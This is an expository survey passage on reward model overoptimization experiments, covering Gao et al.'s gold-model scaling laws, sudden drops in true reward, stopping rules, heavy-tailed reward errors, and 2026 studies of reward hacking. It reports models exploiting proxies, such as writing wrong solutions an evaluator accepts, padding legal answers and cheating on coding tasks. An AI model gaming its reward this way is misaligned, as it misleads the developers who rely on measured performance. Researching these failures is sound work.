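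## When does true performance start to fall in experiments, and how far?

To detect a fall in true performance, researchers need a measure of it that training doesn't use. Most experiments use a substitute for human ratings, such as a second reward model or questions with known answers, because it takes a great many ratings to tell two similar policies apart.

### A reward model in place of people

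In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judgment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

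With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The second formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

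Under these formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its entire gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. For example, a best-of-n curve that peaked at 4 nats would do so at n ≈ 150. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers would still give two-thirds of the peak gain, and the gain would fall to zero only at about 24 million answers.

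Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

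If the gold score and the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising instead of declining. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after longer answers stop being better.

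The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model trained on human choices. An answer that both models overrate counts as an improvement. The two models may well share errors, so quality as judged by people could start to fall before the gold score does.

### How far can the curves be extended?

Both formulas go to minus infinity as d grows, and Gao and colleagues write that the β term leads to "an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit. Their data can't support that claim, because a language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible answers. The gold score therefore has a minimum, and the curve must level off somewhere beyond the data.

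*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true performance. The formula fits well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The two curves diverge at large d, where both are wrong because they fall below zero and a win rate can't.

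Every experiment of this kind covers a limited range of optimization and records a finite fall in true performance, and a curve that later levels off can fit the data as well as one that falls forever. A measured fall therefore can't by itself confirm an unbounded one without an assumption about true utility in situations nobody has measured, like the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make.

### Sudden falls

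Gao and colleagues measured smooth curves, so a developer who could see the gold score would notice the decline as it began. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the fall can also be abrupt. They specified both the true reward and the proxies by hand, so they could measure true performance without relying on a learned model. They trained neural networks of increasing size on nine proxies in four simulated environments.

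| Environment | Proxies | Lowered true reward | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway with little disruption, but networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp, much as in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection, which protected health and the economy but caused political harm that the proxy didn't measure.

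The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, and results from the smaller networks were of little use in predicting how the larger ones would behave. The count of five also depends on how one increases optimization. Pan and colleagues classify a Riverraid proxy that puts too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but when they trained one network on it for longer, true reward rose and then fell.

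### Why there is a turning point, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* estimates how common such turning points are using thousands of small random environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each environment, the researchers drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on the mix of proxies, some nearly identical to the true reward and others almost unrelated to it, and it counts every drop, however small. The paper rescales true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, so no drop could exceed 1.

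The geometry described earlier explains this. Steepest ascent on the proxy has to turn when it hits a face of the solid of possible policies. Whether true reward keeps rising depends on the angle between the new direction and the direction in which true reward increases fastest.

Suppose the true reward has length 1 and points 60 degrees to the left of the proxy, and a face forces the path to turn 45 degrees. If the path turns left, it is 15 degrees from the true reward, and true reward rises by 0.97 per unit of distance. If it turns right, the angle is 105 degrees, and true reward falls by 0.26 per unit.

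A developer who doesn't know which side of the proxy the true reward is on can still stop before the true reward falls if she knows an upper limit θ on the angle between them. She stops once the path's direction is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy. Until then, the path is less than 90° from every reward she considers possible, so the true reward can't fall. Continuing past that point would lower at least one of those rewards.

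In the example, θ is 60 degrees, so the developer has to stop at any turn of more than 30 degrees. This avoids the loss if the path turns right, but if it turns left, she gives up a gain of 0.97 per unit. With a better proxy, she gives up less. If θ is 40 degrees, a 45-degree turn is safe in either direction, because the path is at most 85 degrees from the true reward.

The rule's main practical problem is that nobody can measure θ without knowing the true reward. The developer loses the guarantee if she sets θ too low, and has to stop at almost the first turn if she sets it close to 90 degrees.

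### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

None of these experiments shows whether true performance fell because of rare but enormous errors, the case the tail theorems describe. Kwa and colleagues looked for such errors in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result for Llama's text, since a real base policy doesn't write random tokens.

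The best sequence from the search scored about 2.6 points above average, but Llama would write it with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Using it in 1% of answers would therefore add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. If rewards are normally distributed, an optimizer could raise the average by about five standard deviations with the same 13.35 nats, so it is unlikely to favor this sequence.

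The test's sample of 16,000 reveals almost nothing about answers that appear once in a billion, like those in the power-law example, and its search was far from exhaustive. The test also measured scores instead of errors. Heavy-tailed errors could in principle cancel heavy-tailed true utility and leave light-tailed scores, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that performance fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the errors depended on true utility. The features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They also mention that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones don't. The experiments by Kwa and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

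Some evidence from newer reward models is consistent with this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) plotted a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four distributions were skewed toward low scores, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. But this evidence covers only ordinary answers to very few prompts.

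*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* notes that scores from open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when a policy was trained under a KL penalty to exploit weaknesses in a recent reward model, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a different reward model's ratings of the same outputs rose and then fell. Under penalties that depend more strongly on large density ratios, those ratings leveled off instead.

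This result shows that training can reach unusually high scores that the original samples would miss, but it doesn't confirm the theorems' conditions. An exponential distribution, for example, has a heavier tail than a normal distribution but isn't heavy-tailed. The theorems about KL penalties also concern scores under the base policy, while the experiment measured scores under a policy trained to exploit the reward model.

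### Turning points in newer language models

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the highest gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K nats, no method can gain more than

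σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

When p = 1 and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. In the experiment, the best gold score under best-of-n grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M fits almost as well, so the strongly diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

In their theory, a proxy that uses the comparisons ideally never makes true reward fall, however large K is. It scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so raising the expected proxy reward also raises expected true reward. Limited data alone would therefore make true reward level off. True reward falls only if the proxy uses the data less well, as trained reward models do.

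More accurate judges don't necessarily prevent a fall. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges reasoned in writing first, while others answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, the story-writing models trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings.

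The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point gap means the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the final one about 68% of the time, while a 60-point gap means about 59%. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501, below the final rating of 542 with an untrained judge of the same size.

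With a reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the next largest after about 320, while the two smallest were still near their peaks when the recorded run ended around step 460. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected the turning point, but they measured it by divergence instead of training steps. In a separate test with an immediate judge, the weakest penalty for leaving the base policy gave the highest gold rating.

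The gold judge may be unreliable. Raychev and colleagues trained it on Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it hadn't seen. Yet in one setting, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line when the policy had reached its peak rating with an immediate judge. A different judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

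*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses human ratings as its main measure of true performance. The method reweights a fixed set of rated items, such as summaries, toward those with high proxy scores. For a small KL divergence K, the average human rating rises by approximately A√K + BK. The coefficient A measures how well the proxy agrees with the human ratings, and a negative B means the gain is starting to slow. Since √K is what Gao and colleagues call d, this has the same form as their best-of-n formula.

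Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than a formula with A alone. But they tested only up to 0.10 nats, while even choosing the better of two answers uses 0.19. They point out that a negative B doesn't predict an eventual decline. Their study measures true performance better than the experiments with gold models do, but it doesn't reach the range where those experiments found a fall.

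### Runs checked against correct answers

Questions with known answers let researchers measure true performance without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a deliberately crude proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The model's accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, far below chance.

The share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11% after training. The proxy rewarded responses too long for the 256-token limit, so the model filled the available space and the final line with its answer got cut off. Of the readable answers, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

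How far performance fell therefore depends on how a missing answer is scored. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average score falls only from about 0.10 to 0.03. The loss is much larger for a user who just wanted an answer.

A length limit doesn't explain every such case. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while its training reward rose. The collapse happened again after the developers doubled the maximum length, and they concluded that the reward itself was the cause.

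In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model writes solutions to reasoning problems and is rewarded based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about them. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented this drop in the reported runs.

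True performance doesn't always fall when a model optimizes an imperfect proxy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses the true reward only to check results, not for training. Most of the off-the-shelf models it tested showed little tendency to cheat and could still improve under the proxy. After fine-tuning on data that included cheating, several models learned to exploit the proxy, and some gave up correct solutions to do so. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after the same fine-tuning.

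The timing is also hard to predict. *SimHack* (2026) studies coding tasks and defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts cheat. Models that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. The onset varied between training recipes applied to the same starting model, and between repeated runs of the same recipe. A developer who finds the onset in one run therefore can't assume that it's safe to train the next run for as many steps.
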